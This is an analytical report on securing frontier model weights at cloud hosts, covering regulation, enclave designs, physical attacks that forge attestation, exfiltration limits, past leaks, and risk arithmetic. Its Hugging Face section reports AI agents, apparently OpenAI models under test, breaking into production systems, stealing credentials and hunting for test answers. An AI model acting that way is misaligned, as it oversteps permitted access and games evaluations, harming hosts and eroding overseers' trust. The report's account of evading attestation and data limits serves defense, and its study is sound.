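Both companies' relationships with their hosts differ from Anthropic's. Microsoft has long-term rights to OpenAI's weights, which partly settles whether OpenAI protects them from Microsoft. Amazon has announced no comparable rights, and whether the weights are protected from Amazon is as open a question for OpenAI's models on Bedrock as it is for Claude.

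Google mostly hosts its own models, so a promise about its employees covers many of the people who run the data centers. The exception is Gemini on Google Distributed Cloud, where a customer guards the machines. An RSP-style promise about "insiders" would raise the same difficulty there as at Anthropic, but it would involve the customer's administrators instead of Amazon's.

### The European Union's rules

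Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to ensure adequate cybersecurity for both the model and its physical infrastructure. A developer whose model runs in another party's data center therefore can't meet this duty by securing only its own offices and accounts.

The Act doesn't define "adequate" in detail. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, provides much of that detail. Signing it is voluntary, but developers can use it to show they comply with the Act. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Amazon all signed.

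The code's safety and security chapter comes closer to addressing hosts than any of the developers' own policies do. Signatories are to keep a secure internal register of all devices and locations where model weights are stored. They are also to encrypt stored weights, restrict physical access to data centers, inspect those sites and use confidential computing where appropriate. A signatory may replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same aim.

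The register would show where the copies are, which lists of cloud regions can't do. But it is internal, so the public won't see it. Compiling one could also be difficult because, for Bedrock, Anthropic needs Amazon to report every location correctly.

Under the code, a developer has five days after learning of a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of weights, to notify the EU's AI Office. Here too, the developer may depend on the host to tell it about the breach.

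Amazon, Google and Microsoft signed the code as developers of their own models. Their signatures don't clearly bind them when they host another developer's models. The developer has the legal duty and has to pass it on to the host by contract.

### State laws in the United States

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe how the developer secures "unreleased model weights" against unauthorized changes or transfers by internal or external parties. This covers a host's employees whether or not they count as insiders.

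The law has two weaknesses for hosted models. It sets no minimum level of security, so a developer can comply by describing modest protections accurately. The word "unreleased" is also ambiguous. It probably covers any weights the developer hasn't published, which would include Claude's on Bedrock. But someone could argue that a model is released once customers can use it, which would put the copies at cloud companies outside the requirement.

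SB 53 also requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state, but the theft of weights counts as one only if it leads to death or injury. If a developer found out that a host's employee had copied a model, it might still owe California no report. The European code is stricter, since the breach itself triggers the report.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027 and broadly follows California's approach. According to Williams and Freund, developers' voluntary policies, including Anthropic's, served as a foundation for both state laws and the EU's rules. Anthropic keeps a separate compliance framework for its legal obligations, so breaching its scaling policy wouldn't automatically break the law. But California can fine a developer up to $1 million for a violation, including failing to follow the framework the developer published for the state.

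Trade secret law applies to hosts more directly. A cloud company that copied a developer's weights for its own use could face a lawsuit, and the people responsible could face criminal charges. This gives executives a strong reason not to order such a theft. It does less to deter an employee who expects never to be caught, and a developer can sue only after it discovers the theft.

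## Can weights be protected on machines that someone else controls?

Anthropic's promises and the laws on AI security give a developer little protection against the host's staff with the most system access. Confidential computing is designed to provide that protection through hardware. It makes the weights readable only inside a protected area of the machine, called an enclave or trusted execution environment, which the machine's own operating system can't read.

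Bruce Schneier, in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, explains that an enclave separates the roles of running a chip, securing it and controlling the data. For a hosted model, these roles would belong to the cloud company, the chip maker and the developer. The protection weakens when one company fills two of these roles, and it depends entirely on how hard the hardware is to break.

### From encrypted file to running model

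Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe a design that assumes the attacker controls everything outside the enclave, including the host's machines and network. The design works in six steps, and the developer has to trust different people at each.

1. The developer and the host agree on the program that will run in the enclave. The program is a generic loader with no secrets in it, so both sides can read its source code. Each side then builds it separately and checks that the results match. If only the host built it, the developer couldn't rule out a hidden function for copying the weights. Both still have to trust the suppliers of any outside code and tools.
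2. The developer encrypts the weights and sends them to the host's storage. It has to trust the encryption, and its own staff who can reach the unencrypted original. A thief could still take the encrypted file and wait for the key to leak.
3. The host starts the program in an enclave. The hardware computes a fingerprint of the exact software and signs a report containing it, along with a temporary public key that the enclave has just made. This is attestation. The developer has to trust that the hardware takes the fingerprint correctly and that nobody has stolen the key that signs the reports.
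4. A key service compares the fingerprint with the approved version. The developer has to trust everyone who can edit the service's rules, because they could approve a different program.
5. If the fingerprint matches, the service encrypts the decryption key with the temporary public key and sends it back. The message passes through the host's programs, but only the enclave can open it.
6. The enclave decrypts the weights in protected memory and passes them to the accelerators. The developer now relies on the makers of both kinds of chip, and on the enclave program, which has to read the weights and mustn't send them anywhere else.

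The design only keeps the weights secret. The host can always switch the model off, because it starts the enclave and carries all its messages.

When someone finds a flaw in an enclave program, the developer has to remove that version from the approved list as well as replace it. Otherwise an attacker could start the old version, let it receive the key and then exploit the flaw.

### What changes if the host runs the key service

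Pattern Labs and Anthropic consider three places for the key service, and recommend none of them without reservations.

The most convenient place to keep the decryption key is the cloud company's own key service, in an account that belongs to the developer. Cloud companies already support attestation there, so the developer only has to write the rule for releasing the key. But the cloud company has physical and network access to the service, so it could bypass the rule and decrypt the weights. An outsider who took over the developer's administrator account could also decrypt them by editing the rule to approve himself.

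The developer can instead run the service on its own machine, perhaps with a different cloud company, where the host can't edit the rules. But the developer then has to build a secure key service and write the software that checks the reports, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that it is easy to make mistakes in both. Attackers can also target the connection between the enclave and the service.

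The third place is inside the enclave, which generates the key and never releases it. According to Pattern Labs and Anthropic, RAND's SL4 and SL5 effectively require this. This design is awkward to build because some enclaves have no permanent storage and would lose the key when they restart.

In September 2025, AWS introduced attestation for its rented machines, including those with AI chips, and connected it to its key management service (AWS 2025). Customers could already configure a machine to shut out their own administrators, but they couldn't verify that a particular machine had that configuration. Now a developer can write a rule that releases a key only to machines running approved software.

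This protects a developer well against intruders and its own staff. It protects less well against Amazon, which designs the hardware that signs the report and runs the service that checks it, so in Schneier's terms the same company runs the chip and secures it.

A developer can reduce the risk in any of these arrangements by logging each use of the key. For especially dangerous models, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest keeping the key service offline except when a machine needs to load the weights. That would suit a government site that loads a model once and leaves it running, but it would be harder on Bedrock, where new machines have to start whenever demand rises.

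### How AWS keeps its own operators out of Bedrock

Amazon designed Mantle, the inference engine for Bedrock, to keep its own staff out. AWS's *Exploring the zero operator access design of Mantle* explains that nobody can sign in to the underlying machines because AWS left out the usual remote login tools. Staff manage the service through automation and restricted interfaces, and the machines accept only signed software. AWS adds attestation for the parts of Mantle that handle model weights. AWS's *Endpoints supported by Amazon Bedrock* says the design covers every model on Bedrock, which would include Claude and OpenAI's models.

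If Mantle works as described, it prevents the easiest kind of insider theft, in which a bribed administrator logs in to a server and copies a file. But somebody at AWS still approves and signs the software, and a signed update that copied the weights would pass the checks. Security therefore depends on the people who control updates, a much smaller group than everyone who could otherwise log in. Executives can give orders to that group, so Mantle wouldn't stop the executive-ordered theft that Habryka and Karnofsky argued about.

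AWS's promise is again about customers' data. Its most direct public statement about weights is in *Safely Releasing Frontier Models to Customers*, where its chief information security officer, Amy Herzog, claims "industry-leading privacy and protection for model weights" in Mantle but doesn't explain how the weights are protected. The design post doesn't identify who checks the attestation reports or who holds the keys to the weights. If AWS does both, it is checking its own machines, and Anthropic has to trust AWS that they are in order.

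AWS makes a clearer promise to developers that rent its machines. In 2024 it said that no Amazon employee had any way to get into a rented machine built on Nitro, AWS's own server hardware and software, or to read data sent to the machine's accelerators. AWSInsider (2024) reports that AWS named model weights among the things an infrastructure operator must be unable to access. Here the hardware protects the developer, who is the customer. On Bedrock, AWS's own service team takes the developer's place as the customer, so AWS still has the models even if its infrastructure staff are shut out.

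NCC Group, a security company, reviewed AWS's security claims about Nitro in 2023 (AWS, 2026). Pattern Labs and Anthropic cite the review as third-party verification that Nitro restricts operators' access. The review is good evidence about Nitro in 2023, but it can't cover Mantle or the attestation service for rented machines, because AWS launched both in 2025.

AWS has since added a component and says it has mathematically proved that this component keeps virtual machines apart. (A virtual machine is a section of a server that behaves like a separate computer.) Ali Saidi, a vice president at AWS, says even the company's most privileged operators can interact with Nitro only through authenticated and audited channels. Both claims come from AWS itself. The proof is also about attackers who break out of one virtual machine into another, so it does not establish whether AWS could sign a harmful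 update to Mantle.

Fröhlich and Söldner report in *AWS Sovereign Cloud* that Amazon is extending the promise it makes for Mantle to its European Sovereign Cloud. Amazon has announced its own Nova 2 Lite and open-weight models from Mistral and OpenAI for that cloud. Anyone can already download the open-weight models, so protecting their weights isn't the purpose there.

### NVIDIA's protected accelerators

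NVIDIA offers a confidential computing mode on its accelerators to protect the weights after they leave the main processor. According to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026), the mode covers the weights on the processor, on the link to the accelerators, in the accelerators' memory and on the links between accelerators. An accelerator releases its session keys only after both its own attestation report and the processor's have passed. The paper studies the system's speed and describes how it should behave, so its account isn't evidence of how well the system resists attack.

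A frontier model is too large for one accelerator, so the links between accelerators matter. NVIDIA (2025) lists the modes it supported that August. For Blackwell, then its newest generation, it lists only machines using a single accelerator. A mode for eight accelerators of the older Hopper generation left the traffic between them unencrypted. *Security issues in Protected PCIe mode*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, confirms that a physical attack could expose this traffic, though the reply adds that an attacker might struggle to find equipment for reading NVIDIA's proprietary link.

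The best independent study of the technology is the academic paper *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025). Earlier researchers had reconstructed AI models by intercepting data on the connections inside a machine, and the study found that encrypting those connections makes this harder. Among the gaps it found, NVIDIA encrypts the content of certain messages between the processor and the accelerator but not the information about how those messages are queued. The study's slides describe the technology as "a major step forward" but caution that NVIDIA's proprietary components still hinder outside analysis. Independent researchers can therefore find flaws but can't confirm that the system is secure.

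The mode also has to be switched on. Microsoft says Claude runs on Blackwell Ultra in Azure, but that alone doesn't show whether the mode is on. Anthropic said in 2025 that it was "researching and building" confidential inference, which doesn't mean Claude runs on it. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference*, a LessWrong post, gives one author's forecast of about a 70% chance that both OpenAI and Anthropic will launch systems of this kind by mid-2027.

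Anthropic also uses chips from other makers, and the protections on NVIDIA's hardware don't cover copies of the weights on those chips. If an accelerator has no protection of its own, a host can attach it to an enclave on the main processor. Pattern Labs and Anthropic say this approach "is not airtight", because the weights travel to the accelerator unencrypted.

Gemini on Google Distributed Cloud is harder to protect than any of these, because the customer has the machine on its own premises, can keep it for years and can open it. Any protection that Google claims for Gemini there has to withstand physical tampering. Confidential computing is supposed to let a developer give a customer a model without revealing the weights, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic list this among its uses.

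### Attacks by someone who can touch the machine

Researchers published three physical attacks on enclaves in 2025. The first two were WireTap, which Intel attributes to researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University, and Battering RAM, which it attributes to researchers from KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham. Both teams placed a device on the connection between the processor and its memory, and could use it to attack secrets that Intel's enclaves were protecting, including attestation keys. Both attacks worked on servers with an older type of memory.

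The third attack, TEE.fail, extended WireTap to current servers. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) report building their equipment from second-hand parts for less than $1,000. Earlier work had put the cost of such a setup at around $170,000, and companies that relied on enclaves had argued that only a well-equipped laboratory could carry out such an attack. The same argument now appears in the forum reply about NVIDIA's links, but the cost of reading data from those links could also fall.

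Chuang and colleagues extracted attestation keys from Intel machines that Intel's own checks rated as fully up to date. These keys let them sign reports falsely stating that a program was running in an enclave. They also passed NVIDIA's attestation while running unprotected work, by using a report from an accelerator in a different computer. On a recent AMD processor, they extracted signing keys from a protected virtual machine, despite a feature AMD had added to counter earlier attacks of this kind. They say the results affect nearly all server enclaves on commercially available hardware. They report no attack on Nitro.

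The forged reports are the most serious finding for model weights. If the key service accepted one, it would send the decryption key to an ordinary machine, where a thief could decrypt the whole file without having to read terabytes out of protected memory. The attack would work even if the developer ran the key service, because the service would be following its rules correctly.

The chip makers don't plan to fix this. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) rules out mitigations because physical attacks are out of scope for its product. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) confirms that the attack affects its fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon processors and the Xeon 6, and repeats that such attacks are out of scope. Both positions are consistent with the companies' earlier publications. Wombatech's *New physical attacks are quickly diluting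 secure enclave defenses* (2025), a copy of an Ars Technica report, blames "exaggerated promises and misconceptions" among the companies that build on these chips.

A software update couldn't solve the problem. The processors always encrypt the same data at the same memory address into the same scrambled text, so an observer can tell when a value repeats. *TEE Anchor* (2026) traces both TEE.fail and Battering RAM to this weakness and concludes that fixing it requires new hardware. Intel's older enclaves for personal computers didn't have this weakness. According to Chuang and colleagues, the switch to this kind of encryption allowed enclaves to grow from 512 megabytes of memory to a terabyte, the scale AI needs.

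For now, the main remedy is to keep attackers away from the machines. *TEE Anchor* notes that these attacks require someone to install a device, so guarded data centers are more resistant. Some services have begun to check that a processor is in a known, secure building before they trust its reports, and Chuang and colleagues mention a stricter version that accepts only listed processors. A developer could do the same, and would then reject a forged report from a processor that a thief keeps elsewhere.

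This works against outsiders, but it makes the developer rely on the host's guards again. Chuang and colleagues point out that server enclaves were designed for data centers whose operator provides the physical security, while many customers use them because they don't want to trust the operator. At an Amazon site, cameras and colleagues would make it hard for a technician to install a device unnoticed. At Stargate UAE, G42 would control the guards, so a theft that G42 or its government wanted would not face that obstacle. A customer with Gemini on its own premises would be in the same position as G42.

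Some attacks don't require touching the machine, so guards don't help against them. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software-only attack on AMD's EPYC Milan, an older server processor, that extracted the secret from which the chip derives its attestation key. A developer can exclude Milan from its list of approved processors, but must do so at every site, and a host with many older machines may not want to replace them.

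RAND's SL4 requires enclaves that include protection against physical attacks. Processors whose makers put such attacks out of scope don't meet that requirement on their own, but they do make theft harder for a host's staff. Staff can't steal the weights with just a login. They need either access to the hardware and the skill to attack it, or a flaw in the software.

### How fast the weights could leave

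A thief who gets past the enclave still has to move a very large file, and a limit on outgoing data makes that slow. Moving one terabyte takes about 28 hours at 10 megabytes a second, or about 116 days at 100 kilobytes a second. A two-terabyte model would take twice as long at the slower rate, but a thief who first reduced it from 16 bits per weight to four would need only about 58 days.

Such low limits are possible because answers are small. A token of English text takes up roughly four bytes, so 100 kilobytes a second can carry 25,000 tokens a second, enough for 500 customers who each receive 50 tokens a second. A large site serving 50,000 such customers at once would need 10 megabytes a second. A thief's transfers might pass for ordinary traffic if they used only 1% of that capacity, and they would still copy the terabyte in 116 days. So the limit mostly slows a theft, and someone has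 to notice it before the copying is finished.

The limit can apply only to outgoing data, because a site that received a new one-terabyte model at 100 kilobytes a second would wait 116 days for it. Machines inside the site also have to exchange weights quickly when one of them starts up, so the natural place for the limit is the outer edge of the site, or of the group of machines that holds the weights.

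Each site needs its own limit because the data leaves through that site's connections. A limit on Anthropic's own network does not affect traffic leaving an Amazon building in Ohio. Somebody also has to watch the total across sites, because a thief can choose the site with the loosest limit or combine several. AWS names 20 Regions where Claude Opus 5 can run. Suppose each allowed 100 kilobytes a second and a flaw in Bedrock's software let a thief into all of them. The thief could take a different twentieth of the file from each and have a terabyte in less than six days.

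The limit stops different thieves depending on who enforces it. In Pattern Labs and Anthropic's design, the enclave can communicate only through a tunnel, and the host's programs run the other end. The host can count the bytes passing through but can't read them. The host's limit would still hold if a remote intruder took over the enclave program, but it wouldn't stop a host administrator who can raise it. Even an honest host can leave a gap, for instance by failing to update the list of outside services that an enclave may contact.

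The developer could build the limit into the enclave program and use attestation to check that it is there. The host's staff couldn't change it, but an intruder who took over the program would control the limit too. RAND's SL4 calls for limits in hardware, which an intruder can't change through software, but the people who control the building could still replace the device, run a cable around it or carry a drive out of the building. Using both kinds of limit covers more cases than using either alone.

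A developer that rents machines can limit outbound data on those servers and ask the cloud company to set a second limit at the edge of the site. On Bedrock, AWS has to enforce any such limit. An isolated site like Los Alamos mainly has to stop people from carrying drives out of the building.

Even the strictest limit on outgoing data would also let a decryption key through at once, because a typical key is only 32 bytes long. Pattern Labs and Anthropic allow the encrypted weights to sit in less secure storage. A thief who had copied the weights from there would need to get only the key out of the enclave, so the storage needs a limit on outgoing data too, even though everything in it is encrypted.

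### Which measures work against whom

The entries below are judgments based on the published designs and attacks. They assume the host's executives can give orders to its staff, and the host's government can compel the host or seize the site.

| Measure | Remote intruder | Host administrator | Host executive | Host state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encrypted storage, with the keys outside the host's control | Protects stored copies only | Protects stored copies only | Protects stored copies only | Protects stored copies, including seized disks |
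| Enclave, with a key service run by the developer | Strong, unless the software or chip has a flaw | Strong against logins, weak against physical attacks | Weak if the executive orders a physical attack | Weak, since a state has time and experts |
| Enclave, with a key service run by the host | Strong, unless the intruder can edit the rules | Depends on who can edit the rules | Little | Little |
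| Operator exclusion, as AWS describes it for Mantle | Helps, by leaving no logins to steal | Strong, except against those who control updates | Little | Little |
| Guards, and checks on where a processor is | Stops forged reports from processors elsewhere | Helps, if colleagues would notice tampering | Little | Little |
| Outgoing-data limit enforced by the host | Slows theft | Little against those who can change it | Little | Little |
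| Outgoing-data limit in the attested program | Slows theft, unless the intruder controls the program | Doesn't stop physical removal | Doesn't stop physical removal | Doesn't stop physical removal |

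## What has gone wrong when partners held models or access to them?

Most of the people behind the known losses used a file or a login that someone had given them, so they didn't need the special equipment and skill it takes to break into an enclave. Two developers lost weights this way, after recipients' copies ended up on the internet. In the other cases, intruders or employees got into a restricted model, a host's systems or its confidential documents, but nobody has reported that they took a closed frontier model's weights.

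### Weights that recipients leaked

In early 2023, Meta gave researchers the full weights of LLaMA, its new language model. CyberScoop reported that Meta approved them case by case. Government officials and members of civil society could also get access, according to Vice. Everyone approved received a file they could run and modify without Meta's help.

Within weeks, someone posted a torrent link to a copy of Meta's model on the message board 4chan. People who download a torrent also share the file with others, so Meta had no single server to shut down. Someone also proposed adding the link to Meta's own code page. Vice called it the first public leak of a major technology company's proprietary model. Meta didn't deny the leak, and it defended its practice of sharing models with researchers.

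Vetting applicants couldn't protect the weights for long, because any recipient could make the model public by leaking it or failing to keep their own computers secure.

A model from the French company Mistral leaked in a similar way in January 2024. Mistral had given the weights to a few early-access customers, and a model called "Miqu 70b" then appeared on 4chan. VentureBeat reported that users wondered whether Mistral had leaked it deliberately. On January 31, Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, blamed "an over-enthusiastic employee of one of our early access customers", according to Dataconomy (2024).

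Mensch said the model was an old one that Mistral had "distributed quite openly", and that the company had built it by retraining Llama 2, which Meta had already published. He had an obvious reason to play down the leak, and early tests suggested the model was still valuable. The Decoder reported that it matched or beat Mistral's best open model in most tests, and that in one benchmark only GPT-4 did better.

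The leaked copy was quantized, meaning its weights were stored in fewer bits, and its performance supports RAND's warning that quantized copies are still useful. At four bits each, 70 billion weights take up 35 gigabytes and fit on a cheap memory stick. The copy also carried a watermark, a hidden mark that can help a developer trace a leak. Mensch didn't say whether Mistral had used it to identify the customer.

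No later leak of this kind appears to have been publicly confirmed. The LLaMA and Miqu leaks are a poor guide to Amazon Bedrock, because Meta and Mistral intended the recipients to have the model file, while Bedrock's customers receive only text. They are closer to Gemini running on a customer's own premises, though Google can add encryption there that the recipients of LLaMA and Miqu did not face. But the Mistral case shows that a customer's employee may copy a model without planning to sell it or pass it to a foreign state.

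### Claude Mythos Preview and a contractor's access

Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview to about 40 companies in April 2026 because it considered the model dangerously good at cyberattacks. On April 21, Bloomberg's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had been using it since the day Anthropic announced the limited release. Bloomberg relied on documents and an unnamed person familiar with the matter. According to Jungco's *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic's Mythos AI* (2026), the group also gave Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration.

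One member of the group worked for a contractor that had access to some of Anthropic's systems. To misuse that access, the group had to find the model. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos*, it guessed the model's online location from information about Anthropic's past practices, which hackers had taken from Mercor, a company that supplies AI developers with training data. Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* adds that the hackers had got into Mercor through a flaw in LiteLLM, an open-source tool that Mercor used.

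The group was able to use Mythos, and possibly other unreleased Anthropic models. No one has reported a theft of weights, although Quiroz-Gutierrez's headline uses the word "leaked". Reuters' *Anthropic’s Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026) repeats Bloomberg's finding that the group did not use the model for cybersecurity. The group reportedly kept to simple tasks, such as building websites, so that Anthropic wouldn't notice.

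Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorized access "through one of our third-party vendor environments". It had found no evidence that the activity went beyond its vendors or affected its own systems, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Investigates Uninvited Access to Mythos AI Model*. The company didn't name the vendor, and it doesn't appear to have published the outcome of the investigation. In its statement, Anthropic also didn't describe what the vendor's environment contained. If the environment only passed requests to Anthropic's servers, it never held any weights.

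The incident matters for hosting mainly because of how long the access lasted. The group still had access when Bloomberg published its story, so Anthropic either hadn't noticed or hadn't yet managed to cut it off. Anthropic monitors the use of its models closely and had particular reason to watch this one, but that monitoring wouldn't detect someone copying weights inside a host's building.

David Lindner, the head of information security at Contrast Security, thought such an incident "was bound to happen" because thousands of people at the approved companies probably had access. He also told Fortune that China must already have breached the model. His only evidence was how easily members of an online forum had got in, which doesn't show that anyone could obtain the weights.

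### The stolen Microsoft key

The best-documented breach of a large cloud host did not involve AI. In May and June 2023, a hacking group linked to China read the email of 22 organizations and more than 500 people who used Microsoft's Exchange Online. Its targets included the US commerce secretary and the US ambassador to China, and it downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), a US government inquiry, describes what went wrong.

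Microsoft held both the customers' email and the signing keys that controlled access to it. Its systems use these keys to sign digital passes for users who have logged in, and anyone with a key can forge a pass. The hackers, whom Microsoft calls Storm-0558, had a key from 2016. Microsoft had planned to retire it in March 2021 but had stopped replacing such keys after a replacement caused a major outage. It also had no alert for keys that were too old. The key should have worked only for consumer accounts, but a separate flaw let the hackers use it to open company and government accounts too.

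When the Board finished its review in March 2024, Microsoft still didn't know how or when the hackers had obtained the key. It had investigated 46 hypotheses, including that an insider stole the key when Microsoft created it. In September 2023 the company had published a statement that the key had probably leaked in a file saved after a system crash. It soon realized it had no evidence for this, but didn't correct the statement for six months, and then only after repeated questions from the Board. Whether the hackers had taken other keys also remained unresolved.

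The Board concluded that the intrusion was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture was "inadequate". It found that other cloud companies had controls that Microsoft lacked, so the breach is weaker evidence about security at Amazon and Google. But Google's researchers linked at least one entity behind Storm-0558 to Operation Aurora, the 2009 campaign in which hackers stole intellectual property from Google and studied how companies store the keys to their login systems.

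The stolen key opened email accounts, and nothing public suggests that it opened the storage where Microsoft kept OpenAI's models. But if the host runs the service that holds a model's encryption keys, a thief with a similar key to the host's administrative systems could pose as the developer's administrator and decrypt the weights.

The State Department, not Microsoft, discovered the intrusion. The department had paid extra for a detailed log of who opened its mailboxes and had written its own alert for unusual access, called "Big Yellow Taxi". The alert had raised false alarms before, but the department investigated anyway and told Microsoft the next day. A developer whose model runs on Bedrock couldn't monitor access this way, because AWS doesn't let model developers see Bedrock's logs.

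Microsoft disclosed another breach in January 2024. The Board didn't investigate it, but noted that hackers working for a different state had accessed sensitive corporate email, source code and internal systems.

### Insiders at Google

Linwei Ding was a Google software engineer who worked on the supercomputers in its data centers. Between about May 2022 and April 2023, he copied more than 2,000 pages of confidential information from Google's network into his personal Google Cloud account, according to the US Department of Justice. The Washington Times (2026) reported that the files described the hardware and software Google uses to train and serve large AI models, and a network card it had designed. Accounts of the case don't list any model weights among the files.

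In 2023 Ding founded a company in China that planned to train large models. A jury convicted him in January 2026 of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade secret theft. According to Business Today (2026), the judge later set aside the espionage convictions because the evidence didn't establish that Ding knew or intended that China's government would benefit. Miller (2026) reported in September, in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, that Ding was sentenced to one day less than a year in prison.

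Google's investigators caught Ding, but only after he had been copying files for about a year. The files he took were small enough to pass as ordinary work, which would be harder with a terabyte of weights. Where he put them is more worrying, because a cloud company rents storage to the public in the same data centers where it runs models. An insider could therefore copy weights into a customer account without sending them out of the building. A limit on data leaving the site wouldn't prevent that copying, although it would slow the thief down when moving the weights off site.

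There may be more such cases. In February 2026, a federal grand jury indicted three engineers for conspiring to steal trade secrets from Google and other companies, according to the US Department of Justice's *Silicon Valley Engineers Charged With Stealing Trade Secrets From Leading Tech Companies*. Prosecutors say the engineers sent confidential data to unauthorized places, including Iran. These are accusations, and the trade secrets may not include AI models.

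### The breach at Hugging Face

Hugging Face is much smaller than Amazon or Google, but its main business is storing other people's models. Most are public, but customers can also store private ones. In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face's production systems. OpenAI (2026) later acknowledged that the agents were its own models, which were being tested at the time.

According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the agents got in by supplying a malicious dataset with hidden code, which one of Hugging Face's machines ran when it processed the dataset. The agents then took over the machine, collected credentials and moved into several groups of internal servers over a weekend. They reached internal datasets and, according to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, five customers' datasets, an internal database and some source code.

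Hugging Face found no sign that the agents had altered its public models, but it didn't say in its first disclosure whether they could have copied private ones. The later findings that Dubach summarizes mention customers' datasets but no private weights, which suggests that the agents didn't take any. They seem to have been looking for the test's answers.

A thief could have used the same route to look for weights, and might have had time to copy them. The agents were inside for about two and a half days, long enough to copy a two-terabyte model at 10 megabytes a second. Hugging Face's monitoring caught the intrusion, and the company could reconstruct it from a log of more than 17,000 events. Its experience doesn't show how well Amazon or Google would resist the same attack, but they also have to process files from outsiders.

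### How much does the silence prove?

There is no confirmed public case of anyone taking a closed frontier model's weights from Amazon, Google or Microsoft. The Iranian strikes on AWS's Gulf data centers disrupted services, which is a different kind of loss. The lack of confirmed cases is evidence that no such theft has happened, but its strength depends on what a thief would do with a copy.

Publishing stolen weights exposes the theft. LLaMA and Miqu both drew attention soon after they appeared on 4chan, and a working copy of Claude or GPT would draw far more, so it is very likely that no one has openly leaked one. Extortion would also have a fair chance of becoming public, unless the developer paid quickly and kept quiet.

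A foreign intelligence service or a rival company would keep its copy of stolen weights secret. The Microsoft breach shows how long a theft can go unnoticed even at a company with large security teams. Storm-0558 had to use its stolen key on Microsoft's own systems, where a customer's log eventually recorded the intrusion, whereas someone running stolen weights never has to connect to the victim's systems.

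Even a detected theft may not become public. The Cyber Safety Review Board found that cloud companies don't always disclose flaws in their systems that require no action from customers. Neither the EU's code of practice nor California's law requires a developer to announce a theft publicly, and both developers and hosts would lose business if one were announced.

The lack of reported thefts may also partly reflect a lack of interest. A company that can get much of what it wants through distillation, as US agencies accuse six Chinese firms of doing, has less reason to bribe a technician. That could change if developers get better at blocking distillation.

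The record is also short. Microsoft has sold OpenAI's models commercially since 2023. Amazon has sold Claude since 2023, and Google has since 2024. That is roughly ten host-years, counting one for each year a company has hosted. The table shows how likely ten host-years without a public case would be under different assumed yearly chances. These chances are examples, not estimates, and the calculation treats the years as independent.

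| Chance that a host loses weights in a given year | If every theft becomes public | If one theft in five becomes public |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 98% |
| 5% | 60% | 90% |
| 10% | 35% | 82% |
| 30% | 3% | 54% |

If every theft became public, the record would be strong evidence against a 30% yearly chance of theft, but it would barely help distinguish 1% from 5%. The second column is probably closer to the truth for thefts by states, and may even be too optimistic. In that column, ten host-years with no publicly known theft would be more likely than not even if each host had a 30% chance of losing weights every year.

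## How much does each added site raise the chance of theft?

The public record is too short to show how often a host loses model weights, but probability can still show how the risk changes when a developer adds a site. Nobody has published real values for the chances involved, so all the percentages, costs and site counts in the calculations are examples chosen to keep the arithmetic simple.

### If every site were independent

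Suppose a developer keeps its weights at two sites, and the weights have a 1% chance of being stolen from each in a given year. The chance of no theft at either site is 99% × 99%, or 98.01%, so the chance of at least one theft is 1.99%.

For any number of independent sites, the yearly chance of at least one theft is

P = 1 − Π(1 − pᵢ)

where pᵢ is the chance at site i, and Π means multiplying together the terms for all the sites. Twenty sites at 0.5% each give about 9.5%, slightly less than the 10% from adding the chances up, because some unlucky years would have more than one theft.

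This formula counts a year with three thefts as no worse than a year with one. *You Only Die Once* (Heal and Kunreuther, 2003) analyzes risks where the harmful event can happen only once. That assumption fits if a thief publishes the weights, since nobody then needs to steal them again. It fits less well if a foreign state steals a copy and keeps it secret, because a later theft by a terrorist group would do new harm.

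If the existing sites have a combined chance of theft P, adding a site with chance p raises the total by p × (1 − P). When P is small, the increase is nearly p, and good security at the existing sites does not reduce it.

### Sites that share an operator

Real sites aren't independent, because those under one operator share administrators, software and often keys. Someone who could sign a harmful update to Bedrock's serving engine might be able to send it to both Ohio and Melbourne. The stolen Microsoft key similarly gave access to email accounts at many organizations.

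A better formula separates the two kinds of failure:

P = 1 − (1 − q)^k (1 − r)^n

Here k is the number of operators and n is the number of sites. For each operator, q is the chance that a thief gets the weights through something its sites share, such as an administrator's login. For each site, r is the chance of a theft through a weakness at that site alone, such as a technician who takes a bribe.

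The table starts with three operators and 60 sites, a q of 1% and an r of 0.05%.

| Arrangement | Yearly chance of at least one theft | Increase in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Three operators, 60 sites | 5.8% | – |
| One more ordinary site | 5.9% | 0.05 |
| Twenty more ordinary sites | 6.8% | 0.9 |
| A fourth operator, before counting its sites | 6.8% | 0.9 |
| One extra site with a 5% risk of its own | 10.5% | 4.7 |

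Considered alone, each site has a yearly chance of theft of about 1.05%, which is q and r together. Treating 60 such sites as independent gives a total of 47%, which is eight times too high because it counts each operator's shared weakness once for every site.

In this example, a new operator adds as much risk as 20 ordinary sites because q is assumed to be 20 times r. If r were 0.5%, a new operator would add only as much risk as two sites, and local weaknesses at the 60 sites would alone give a 26% chance of theft. Most of the intruders in the known incidents didn't need to enter a data center, which suggests that r is small compared with q. But the known incidents may undercount thefts at sites, because a secretly copied disk might never be discovered.

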